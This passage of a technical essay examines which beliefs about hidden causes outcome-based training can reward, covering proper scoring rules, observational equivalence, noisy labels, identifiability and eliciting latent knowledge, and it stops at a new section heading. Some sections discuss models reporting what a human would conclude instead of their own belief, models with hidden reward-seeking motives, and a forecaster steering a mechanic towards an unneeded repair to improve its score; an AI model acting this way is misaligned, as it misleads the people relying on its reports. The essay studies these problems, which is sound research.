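# Which Beliefs About Hidden Causes Outcome-Based Training Can Reward

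## What does it mean for training to reward a belief about a hidden cause?

Outcome-based training shapes a machine learning model with a score that depends only on the model's output and on results the trainers can observe. The model answers a question, makes a forecast or takes an action, and the trainers observe a result. A formula computes the score from the output and the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the score improves on average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. Its developers used a fixed rule to check final answers to mathematics problems, ran the model's programs against prepared test cases, and gave a further reward for responses in the required format.

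A hidden cause, or latent variable, is something the scoring party does not observe but that affects what it does observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody records it. The developers can therefore reward a correct answer about the temperature, but they cannot base a reward directly on whether the sun was shining.

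Whether a cause is hidden depends on the observer. Neptune was a hidden cause of irregularities in the orbit of Uranus for every astronomer until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Observers with the same data can also differ in how well they infer a hidden cause. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator who cannot interpret it. The true shapes of the objects around the drone are hidden from both the operator and the drone's software, but the software may guess them far better.

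A hidden cause affects the observations, so a model with the right belief about it will often predict them better. A score based on those predictions can then reward the belief without measuring the cause. In other cases, the right belief doesn't raise the score.

### Belief, report and behaviour in new situations

On one philosophical view, a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and holds that belief predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this definition to test language models for beliefs. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they gave the models 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds.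 They then fitted a single degree of belief between 0 and 1 to each case and checked whether it predicted responses they had held back. For highly capable models it did, with a ranking accuracy of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 (0.5 would be chance). Weaker models were much less predictable.

Such a number summarises behaviour, and different summaries may fit equally well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that many similar attributions of belief can yield identical predictions in the situations of interest, and that there may be no fact about which belief the system really has. Other researchers look for beliefs inside the network and set conditions that an internal state must meet to count as one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes accuracy and coherence among these conditions, and warns that coherence alone is too weak a test. Here,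 a model's belief about a hidden cause is whatever probability its predictions and actions are based on, however the network stores it.

A model that monitors an industrial pump might forecast whether the pump's alarm will sound tomorrow. Its forecasts may rest on a belief about why the alarm keeps sounding, for instance that a bearing is wearing out. If an engineer asks "Is the bearing worn?", the model's answer is a report, which need not match the belief. The model may have learned to translate what its forecasts rest on (a direct translator) or to say what a human looking at the same gauges would conclude (a human simulator). A further question is what the model does in a situation unlike its training, such as after a mechanic has fitted a new bearing.

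A reward for accurate forecasts acts on a model's belief about a hidden cause, because the belief helps produce the forecasts. It doesn't act on the model's report of that belief unless the trainers also ask for the report and have something to score it against. It influences behaviour in new situations only indirectly, through what the model has learned. Belief and report can still be close. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measurements of the belief inferred from their behaviour, especially in the most capable models. But the unknowns in their three domains were all recorded facts, so this is weaker evidence about questions whose answers nobody can look up.

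### What a squared-error score rewards

Suppose the model states a probability p that the alarm will sound, and let y be 1 if it sounds and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², and lower is better. Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 because, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". To see why it works, take a forecaster who thinks the true probability is q. The score this forecaster expects from stating p is

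q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't influence q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score reaches its minimum, q(1 − q), only when the forecaster honestly reports p = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, states the same result.

A score with this property is strictly proper. In Waghmare and Ziegel's general definition, a forecaster who believes the distribution Q expects a smaller penalty from announcing Q than from announcing any other distribution. Many reasonable-looking scores, such as absolute error, |p − y|, are not strictly proper. A forecaster who thinks the alarm has a 0.6 chance of sounding expects an absolute error of 0.48 if they report 0.6, but only 0.40 if they report 1.

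Developers already train language models on such scores. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. The reward was mainly the negative Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from their best model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, their frontier benchmark, and 0.151 for the market's prices.

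Experiments by Turtel and colleagues also show that a proper score does not guarantee honest probabilities if the training algorithm distorts it. The standard version of one algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their spread, which shrinks the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. A model trained with this version and without further safeguards placed 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers dropped the division, the share fell to 7.9%. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that rewarding a model on a single realised outcome can also teach it reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

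These rewards don't depend on why an event happened. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) uses a general model of truthful elicitation that includes scoring rules as a special case. In that model, the expected score of any given forecast is linear in the forecaster's probability distribution over the observed outcome. A belief about causes therefore affects the expected score only if it changes that distribution. Even a strictly proper score doesn't favor one such belief over another if both imply the same distribution.

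### Why observationally equivalent beliefs tie

The point holds for every reward computed from observables, not only for scores on forecasts. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything observed. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines the term in nearly this way for statistical models. The central principle is that if two hypotheses about a hidden cause are observationally equivalent in every training condition, and models holding them produce the same outputs, then any reward computed from observables has the same expected value for both. Training can then favor one over the other only through its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process prefer one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well.

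The proof is short. Write x for the input (including anything that has happened so far), a for the model's output, y for the observed result and R(x, a, y) for the reward. A hypothesis h about the hidden cause implies a probability P_h(y | x, a) for each result. A model that holds h expects the output a to earn

Σ_y P_h(y | x, a) · R(x, a, y).

For two observationally equivalent hypotheses, these probabilities agree for every input, output and result, so the sums agree too. If two models each hold one of the hypotheses and choose the output they rate best, they will rank the options identically. We should therefore expect them to choose the same output, provided they break ties in the same way.

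Now score both models in the real world, where results follow some distribution P*(y | x, a) that may match neither hypothesis. If π(a | x) is the probability that a model gives output a to input x, its average reward is

Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π(a | x) Σ_y P*(y | x, a) · R(x, a, y).

The model's belief about the hidden cause affects this expression only through π. By assumption, π is the same for both models, so both have the same average reward.

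More data of the same kind does not help, because the proof already uses exact averages. Econometricians are used to asking what observable data could reveal before they estimate anything, and Lewbel (2018) writes in *The Identification Zoo* that this question logically precedes estimation.

Trainers could try to break the tie by asking about the cause directly. The two models may then answer differently, one with "wear" and the other with "faulty sensor", and trainers can reward one answer over the other. But if everything the trainers observe is equally probable under either cause, the favoured answer has the same expected reward whichever cause is real. Trainers can therefore teach the model to say "wear", but they cannot use these observations alone to teach it to say "wear" when the bearing is worn and something else when it is not.

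Training may be much more likely to produce one model than the other even when both earn the same reward, because its starting network and update steps can make one solution easier to find. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar error. It attributes the problem to the predictors' different inductive biases, which lead them to generalise differently when the data change. Researchers can try to measure such a bias with the method in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which repeatedly fits a trained model to small synthetic datasets and examines how it extrapolates. For example, the method could test whether a model trained on planetary orbits favours functions that obey Newtonian mechanics.

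The same reasoning applies to motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares an AI that wants reward for its own sake, one that seeks reward to gain influence for some long-term goal, and one driven by a patchwork of narrower habits. In a simplified picture of training, all three can be maximally rewarded, and which one emerges depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, such as simplicity, speed of computation and habits left over from earlier training. The essay adds that real training rarely pushes a model all the way to the optimum, so a model may also end up with motives that score slightly worse. This qualification matters for beliefs too. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the distinction between motives matters because very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different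 results in deployment.

### A worked example: the pump

Let the pump's alarm have two possible causes, a worn bearing or a faulty sensor. Under either cause it sounds tomorrow with probability 0.6. One model, holding belief A, gives wear a probability of 0.8. Another, holding belief B, gives it 0.2. Their forecasts are

A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6
B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.6

The two models disagree sharply about the state of the machine, but they have the same squared error every day, 0.16 when the alarm sounds and 0.36 when it stays silent. The expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both.

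Now a mechanic replaces the bearing. This is an intervention: someone sets a variable from outside instead of watching the value it happens to take. If wear was the cause, the probability of an alarm drops to 0.1. If the sensor was at fault, it stays at 0.6. The forecasts separate:

A: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20
B: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50

Suppose A is right, so 80% of pumps in this condition have worn bearings. The alarm then sounds after 20% of replacements. A's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. B's is higher by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. The table gives the expected errors for this and other cases.

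| Situation | Share of pumps with worn bearings | Expected error, belief A | Expected error, belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing left in place | Any | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bearing replaced | 100% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Bearing replaced | 80% (A is right) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Bearing replaced | 20% (B is right) | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Bearing replaced | 0% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A single replacement is weak evidence for either belief. Even if A is right, the alarm sounds one time in five, and A's error is then 0.64 against B's 0.25. A's average advantage is 0.09 per pump, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the advantage reaches twice its standard error only after nearly thirty replacements.

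Even with the intervention, the score rewards only the forecast of 0.20, which a model can reach with a different belief about wear. It could be certain that the bearing was worn but think that a new bearing only lowers the alarm probability to 0.2. That model ties with A both before and after the replacement. Trainers can infer the weight on wear from the forecast only if they already know the probabilities 0.1 and 0.6.

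The example also assumes that the mechanic does not use the forecasts to decide whether to replace the bearing. A model with belief A expects an error of 0.24 if the bearing is left in and 0.16 if it is replaced. If its forecasts influence the decision, it can lower its expected error by steering the mechanic towards a replacement, whether or not one is needed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) works through a similar case with the Brier score. The forecaster gives a good outcome a probability of 0.2 under one action and 0.25 under the other, so the decision-maker picks the second, although the first is better. The forecast for the second action is correct, and the misleading forecast for the first is not penalised because only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored.

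### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a closely related distinction between the information in a model that its trainers can access and the information they can't. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes the second kind as, roughly, any information a model has that an outside party cannot reliably learn. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Trainers can compare its predictions with what she says. The model may well represent Alice's thoughts in detail, because thoughts help to explain speech, and still be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" He lists other pairs of accessible and inaccessible facts. One pair, which closely resembles the pump example, is whether a machine will break tomorrow and whether a component has damage that is hard to observe.

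Christiano describes two ways information can become accessible. The obvious one is to check it directly, using other information that is already accessible. This includes experiments, so trainers who can run randomised trials can check, at least probabilistically, what Alice would do under various conditions, but they cannot check counterfactual claims about conditions they cannot create. Christiano treats checkability as a matter of degree, but for simplicity he asks whether a claim can be tested even once during training.

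The other route is transfer. The simplest model that correctly answers checkable questions may also correctly answer some uncheckable ones without further training. If a model forecasts the next day by simulating the physics accurately, the same simulation may work for the next year. Christiano called such transfer "dicey" even for long-range forecasts, and he thought it unlikely for Alice's thoughts. A model that predicts her speech may already compute nearly everything needed to describe what she is thinking, but it needs additional machinery to turn its internal representation into a description, and it can predict her speech accurately without that machinery.

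Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* restates the problem using an imagined world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Researchers there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. The researchers can check every prediction, but doing so does not give them a theory of gravitation.

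A commenter on Christiano's essay objected to counting transfer as a route, because the simplest model that answers the checkable questions might answer the others falsely or misleadingly, and nothing in training would reveal this. Christiano replied that his definition requires the transfer to be correct, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made that weight accessible. The commenter answered that this does not help anyone who cannot tell whether the transfer is correct.

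In practice the commenter is right. Christiano's definition describes which answers will turn out to be true, but trainers need to know which ones to rely on. By the central principle, training reward cannot separate two models that agree on everything checked and differ on the rest. Relying on transfer therefore means betting on inductive bias, which may be reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than the training score, such as a later check or an examination of the model's internals. The commenter allowed for one more possibility, a strong guarantee that the model remains reliable outside its training conditions.

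## When do observable outcomes determine what a model should believe about a hidden cause?

Beliefs about a hidden cause that predict the same outcomes tie under any outcome-based score, so outcomes can single out one belief only if every rival makes different predictions. Whether the predictions differ depends on how probable each outcome is under each state of the cause. Sometimes trainers know these probabilities, for example because they have measured a test's error rate. More often the model has to learn them together with the belief, which is much harder.

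### When trainers know the link

Let the cause have a finite number of states. Trainers know T(y | h), the probability of outcome y in state h, and this probability doesn't change with the model's input. A model that gives the states probabilities q(h) should then forecast outcome y with probability

Σ_h T(y | h) · q(h).

A score rewards the full belief if a model can maximize its expected score only by stating the belief it holds, whatever that belief is. Such a score exists exactly when the states' outcome distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no state's distribution is a weighted combination of the others, even when negative weights are allowed.

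To see why independence is necessary, suppose it fails. Then there are weights v(h), not all zero, for which Σ_h T(y | h) · v(h) = 0 for every outcome y. Each state's outcome probabilities sum to 1, so adding these equations over all y shows that the weights sum to zero. Adding a small multiple of v to the uniform belief therefore gives a different valid belief that assigns the same probability to every outcome as the uniform belief does. Any report has the same expected score under both beliefs, so no score can make the honest report the only best choice under each.

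Independence is also sufficient, because it means that different beliefs imply different forecasts. Trainers can apply any strictly proper score for the outcome, such as the Brier score, to the forecast implied by the model's stated belief. The model then gets its best expected score only by stating its real belief, since any other belief would imply a different forecast.

Suppose a patient has no infection, a viral infection or a bacterial one, and the probability of fever is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 respectively. A model certain of a viral infection forecasts fever with probability 0.5, and so does a model evenly split between no infection and a bacterial one. A single yes-or-no outcome can never separate three states, but two fever readings can if they are independent given the state. The first model expects fever both times with probability 0.25, and the second with probability 0.41.

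Noisy labels are a practical case of a known link. When data labellers sometimes record the wrong answer, the true label is a hidden cause of the recorded one. If a yes-or-no label flips with known probability r, trainers can score the model on the label they see, using

corrected score = [(1 − r) · S(seen label) − r · S(other label)] / (1 − 2r),

where S is the score they would have used with clean labels. Say the true label is "yes". The trainers see "yes" with probability 1 − r and "no" with probability r. On average the S(no) terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − r)² − r²] · S(yes) / (1 − 2r). The bracket equals 1 − 2r, so the expected corrected score is exactly S(yes).

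This correction comes from work on learning with noisy labels, in particular a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, which *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) credits for the binary case. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), van Rooyen and Williamson extended it to any finite set of labels. They call a noise process reconstructible if its matrix of probabilities has a left inverse, which is the linear-independence condition in matrix form, and they prove that any loss on clean data then has a corrected version on noisy data. The correction also covers missing labels. If a database omits some real faults but contains no false ones, labels flip in only one direction, and trainers can correct for this unless the database omits every fault.

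Without the correction, a strictly proper score rewards the wrong belief. If r is 0.2 and the model is 90% sure that the true label is "yes", the seen label will be "yes" with probability 0.74, so the model scores best by reporting 0.74. Correcting with the wrong r also distorts the report. In this example, trainers who assume r = 0.1 would reward a report of 0.8, and those who assume r = 0.3 would reward a report of 1.

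An identity in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) implies that a constant flip rate doesn't change which model scores best if a report's scores under the two labels always add up to the same number. Absolute error meets this condition, since |p − 1| + |p − 0| = 1. But no score that meets it is strictly proper, because the best report then depends only on whether "yes" is more or less likely than "no".

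The correction also makes the score noisier. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that reconstructible noise multiplies their upper bound on the error by a constant but doesn't change how fast the bound shrinks with more data. The constant is the ratio of the largest corrected score to the largest original one, which for a Brier score is (1 − r)/(1 − 2r). At r = 0.2 the ratio is 1.33, so the same guarantee requires about 1.8 times as much data. At r = 0.4 it is 3, and the guarantee requires nine times as much. At r = 0.5 the label is random regardless of the true outcome, so no amount of data helps.

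### Learning enough to act

A model may not need a complete belief about the hidden cause to choose well. Suppose a laboratory test can distinguish a bacterial infection from a viral one but cannot distinguish two bacterial strains, and the same antibiotic cures both strains. Outcomes then don't determine what the model should believe about the strain, but the model can still learn from them when to prescribe the antibiotic.

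Partial monitoring is the theory of problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a signal, but not necessarily the resulting loss. Learning depends on whether the signals reveal the difference in loss between neighbouring actions. Roughly, two actions are neighbours if the best choice can switch directly from one to the other as beliefs change. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024) defines two neighbouring actions as globally observable if the learner can reconstruct this difference by adding up one number for each available action, where each number depends only on that action and its signal. They are locally observable if the signals from those two actions are enough.

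*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes a classification of these problems by regret, the learner's total loss beyond that of the best single action in hindsight. The best achievable worst-case regret over n rounds grows roughly as √n if all neighbouring actions are locally observable, and as n^(2/3) if they are only globally observable. If they are not even globally observable, regret grows in proportion to n, so the learner keeps making costly mistakes at the same rate. (If there are no neighbouring actions at all, one action is always best and regret is zero.)

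The n^(2/3) case arises when a model can get the information it needs only by taking a loss. For example, a model might accept or reject parts and learn whether it was right only if it orders an audit, which adds as much loss as a mistake. Audits reveal which choice is better, but the model has to limit how many it orders.

### When the link is unknown

Now suppose that nobody knows how reliable the observations are. A hidden cause is present half the time, and two yes-or-no indicators each match it with some accuracy. Given the cause, their errors are independent. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the indicators agree with probability

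a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

The two indicators agree with probability 0.68 if their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.8, or if they are 0.9 and 0.725. In both cases each indicator is "yes" half the time, so the joint distribution is the same, with probability 0.34 for each kind of agreement and 0.16 for each kind of disagreement.

The two hypotheses are therefore observationally equivalent, but they disagree about the cause. If the first indicator says "yes" and the second says "no", equal accuracies make the evidence cancel out, and the belief that the cause is present stays at 0.50. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.725 the belief should be 0.2475/0.32, or 0.77. More extreme hypotheses fit just as well:

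| Accuracy of first indicator | Accuracy of second indicator | Belief after "yes, yes" | Belief after "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So the data narrow the belief to between 0.94 and 1 when both indicators are "yes", assuming both are better than chance. When the indicators differ, the data don't constrain the belief at all.

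A third indicator resolves this if its errors are also independent of the others' given the cause. Write c = 2a − 1 for each indicator, so that c is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect indicator. The correlation between any two indicators is the product of their values of c. With three indicators there are three correlations, and

c₁² = (correlation of 1 and 2) × (correlation of 1 and 3) / (correlation of 2 and 3).

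Suppose the third indicator has an accuracy of 0.7. If the first two both have an accuracy of 0.8, the correlations are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, which gives c₁ = 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8 for the first indicator. If the first two instead have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.725, the correlations are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.18, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.9 for the first. The square root can also be negative, which means swapping the labels "present" and "absent" and replacing each accuracy by one minus itself. The data cannot rule this out, so someone has to specify which state is "present".

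The third indicator also lets a training score distinguish between different beliefs about the accuracies. After "yes, no", a model that believes the accuracies are 0.8 and 0.8 forecasts a third "yes" with probability 0.50. A model that believes 0.9 and 0.725 forecasts 0.61. If either model is right, the other's Brier score is about 0.012 worse on these cases.

Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem in 1977 that covers the general case, in which the cause has r states and the indicators can have any number of values. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) made the theorem widely applicable. For each indicator, let k be the largest number such that any k states have linearly independent distributions over that indicator's values. If the three indicators' k values add up to at least 2r + 2, and every state has nonzero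 probability, the data determine the probability of each state and the distribution of each indicator in each state, up to swapped labels. For two states, the condition on k is that each indicator has a different distribution in each state.

With more states, more indicators may be needed. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no indicators are enough for r states, where the brackets mean rounding up, so ten states need at most nine. The result is generic, which means it can fail only for a set of parameter values with zero volume, such as those where an indicator does not depend on the cause. It also assumes that the number of states is known.

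Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the data determine a model's parameters. For example, a model with three hidden states and four yes-or-no indicators has 14 unknown parameters, and the data provide 15 independent numbers. But the set of distributions the model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

All these results require the indicators to be independent given the cause. Indicators that share an error can look like good evidence for a cause that doesn't exist.

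### Continuous causes

Many hidden causes, such as the position of an object or the severity of a disease, vary continuously. If trainers allow any smooth relationship between such causes and the observations, the observations fall far short of determining the causes, even if the causes are independent of one another and the observations contain no noise (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999). For any two continuous measurements, we can define the first "cause" as the percentile of the first measurement, and the second as the percentile of the second measurement among cases with the same first measurement. These two percentiles are independent, and together they reproduce the data exactly, whatever the real causes were.

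Another construction mixes the real causes. Suppose they are two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables. A model can use these mixtures as its causes and undo the mixing when it predicts the observations. This also works for causes with other distributions, because the model can first convert each of them to a normal variable. Locatello and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no machine learning method can reliably separate the underlying factors of unlabelled data without some inductive bias in the model or some structure in the data.

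Several kinds of structure can help, the first of which is a change of environment. Suppose that in a second environment z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. The real causes are still independent, but the two mixtures now have a correlation of magnitude 0.6. Requiring the causes to be independent in both environments therefore rules out the mixtures.

Change over time can also distinguish the real causes from mixtures of them. If z₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, and z₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1, then each mixture helps to predict the other's next value, while neither real cause does so for the other. If both causes changed at the same speed, this clue would disappear. An intervention that changes only z₁ also reveals the mixtures, because it changes both of them. These examples exclude one simple rotation, but theorems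 for nonlinear relationships require enough variation to exclude every curved alternative as well.

Observations over time also help identify discrete causes. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state can change from step to step and produces an observation at each one. Given the present state, the past, present and future observations are independent of one another, so Allman and colleagues can treat them as three indicators of that state. They show that 2r − 1 consecutive observations are generically enough to identify a model with r states, and that fewer can be enough when each observation has more than two possible values. For example, a model with five states needs at most nine yes-or-no observations, or five observations with three possible values each.

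### What next-token prediction determines

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and receives a logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and has another vector g(y) for each possible token y. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Does predicting the correct probabilities require particular features in f?

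At least one ambiguity always remains, because multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix and making the opposite adjustment to every g(y) leaves all the predictions unchanged. This is the only ambiguity when two models have equal dimension and satisfy a diversity condition, meaning that their vectors span the whole space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both requirements. It proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their vectors that affect the predictions are related by such linear maps. Any other component of f can vary freely.

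Models that make the same predictions must share some linear properties, but not all. Suppose a linear formula can compute from f(x) how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" followed the text. Marconato and colleagues show that if the formula relies only on components of f(x) that affect the predictions, a linear formula can do the same in every model with the same predictions. Parallel vectors are not always preserved in this way. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model but only partly parallel in another with the same predictions.

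The unconstrained components can matter later. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) describes an example in which one part of the hidden state predicts the next token perfectly, while another part drifts at random and never affects the predictions. Some recent systems run the hidden state forward for several steps without producing tokens. If the drift adds a squared error of ρ at each step, the total after H steps is Hρ, and the training score does not reflect it.

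Real models' predictions never match exactly, and near-matches are much less informative about their features. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose predictions are as close as one likes in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in logarithmic score, but whose features are not related by any linear map. They rearrange which token vectors are neighbours while making both models nearly certain of the same top answer. The remaining differences concern tokens with tiny probabilities, so they barely affect the score. The researchers found a similar pattern in image classifiers they trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Two models can therefore both have nearly perfect training scores without having similar features.

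*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models have similar logits on average, their features are nearly related by a linear map. Logits are the raw values f(x) · g(y) before the model converts them into probabilities. A small KL divergence guarantees similar logits only if no probability is too small, and even then the guarantee is weak. If every token has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000, the bound is about 53 million times the divergence.

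One experiment tested the consequences by training student networks to imitate a teacher that had learned both the species of birds in images and an attribute such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence matched the teacher on species, but a linear readout of their features identified the attribute only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. Students trained to match the teacher's logits did much better, and the best version came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. Trainers who have only outcomes can't use this remedy, because outcomes don't come with logits.

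Models trained separately seem to share much of their structure. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared how ten language models rank pairs of texts by similarity. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 when he measured similarity from the models' predictions, and 0.62 when he used activations in the middle layers. The second correlation is an empirical finding about these models, since a model's activation coordinates could change without changing any of its predictions. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that each input token must have a similar influence in models with similar logits, provided that the models' responses are smooth, depend enough on the latest token and depend less on distant ones.

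### Agreement between models and agreement with the world

Two models can share a feature that doesn't correspond to a real hidden cause. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where repeated training gives the same features up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, where the features match the hidden factors that generated the data.

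Their main theorem extends statistical identifiability to the inner layers of many kinds of network. If the final outputs are identifiable and the later layers don't stretch or squeeze distances much, the inner features are nearly the same in every run, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. Independent component analysis, a standard technique, can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Structural identifiability requires a similar assumption about the process that generated the data, as well as a network that reconstructs the data perfectly. Nobody can confirm such an assumption from the observations alone. Nelson and colleagues say the same of an earlier theorem, whose condition researchers could check only if they already had the true factors. The approach still separated biological differences from artefacts of the laboratory batch in microscope images of cells.

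For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect features to hidden concepts such as topic or sentiment. They assume that discrete concepts generate both the context and the next token, which are independent given the concepts. They then prove that

f(x) ≈ A · [log P(concepts | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concepts, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. If this is right, next-token training gives a model features that carry its beliefs about hidden concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a version in which the features are a linear mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts.

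The approximation by Liu and colleagues becomes accurate when the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and *Concept Component Analysis* requires the context alone to almost determine them. The theorems therefore apply best to causes that can be inferred almost completely from the text. Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent may shape a sentence without being visible in it, and the approximation may be poor for such a cause. The matrix A can also lose information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, but a typical feature vector has only a few thousand dimensions, so one cannot in general solve the equation for all the probabilities.

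### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two predictors, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he has chosen, without assuming that either one matches the truth.

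Her variable must also satisfy redundancy, meaning that each observation alone must be enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. We can measure it from a small region of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one region by observing another far away.

Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable contains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including anything that each of them determines alone. It is necessary because Bob could choose X₁ itself as his hidden variable, which satisfies mediation because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in that case, X₁ must determine it. The same argument applies to X₂.

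Exact natural latents are rare. One exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from either observation, and the observations are independent given that quantity. The two indicators with accuracies of 0.8 have no such quantity, because nothing about one can be inferred with certainty from the other.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then with two observations the uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore bounds the uncertainty about the median given the coin's bias at about 0.12 bits.

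This bound is useless for the two indicators. Each one alone leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the cause, so the theorem allows 1.44 bits, but a yes-or-no variable can have at most 1. The bound becomes useful when there are many indicators. If 50 independent indicators of accuracy 0.8 are divided into two groups of 25, a majority vote in either group is wrong only about once in 2,700 cases. Each group leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the cause, so any variable that explains the dependence between the groups must determine the cause to within 0.01 bits.

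Average uncertainty can be small even when there are large disagreements in particular cases. Under a bound of 0.12 bits, Alice's variable could still be as uncertain as a fair coin toss given Bob's in 12% of cases. In Carol's coin example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, where the median could easily go either way. A small average may therefore not reassure trainers who care most about unusual situations.

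The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same observations, and Bob's variable to account for all the dependence between those observations. A neural network might predict well without any single variable that does this. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to use natural latents, because such a variable is the smallest one that explains the dependence, so limited capacity favours it. That expectation concerns inductive bias and is not part of the proof. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, and someone still has to find it.

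## Which hidden causes must a model represent in order to score well?

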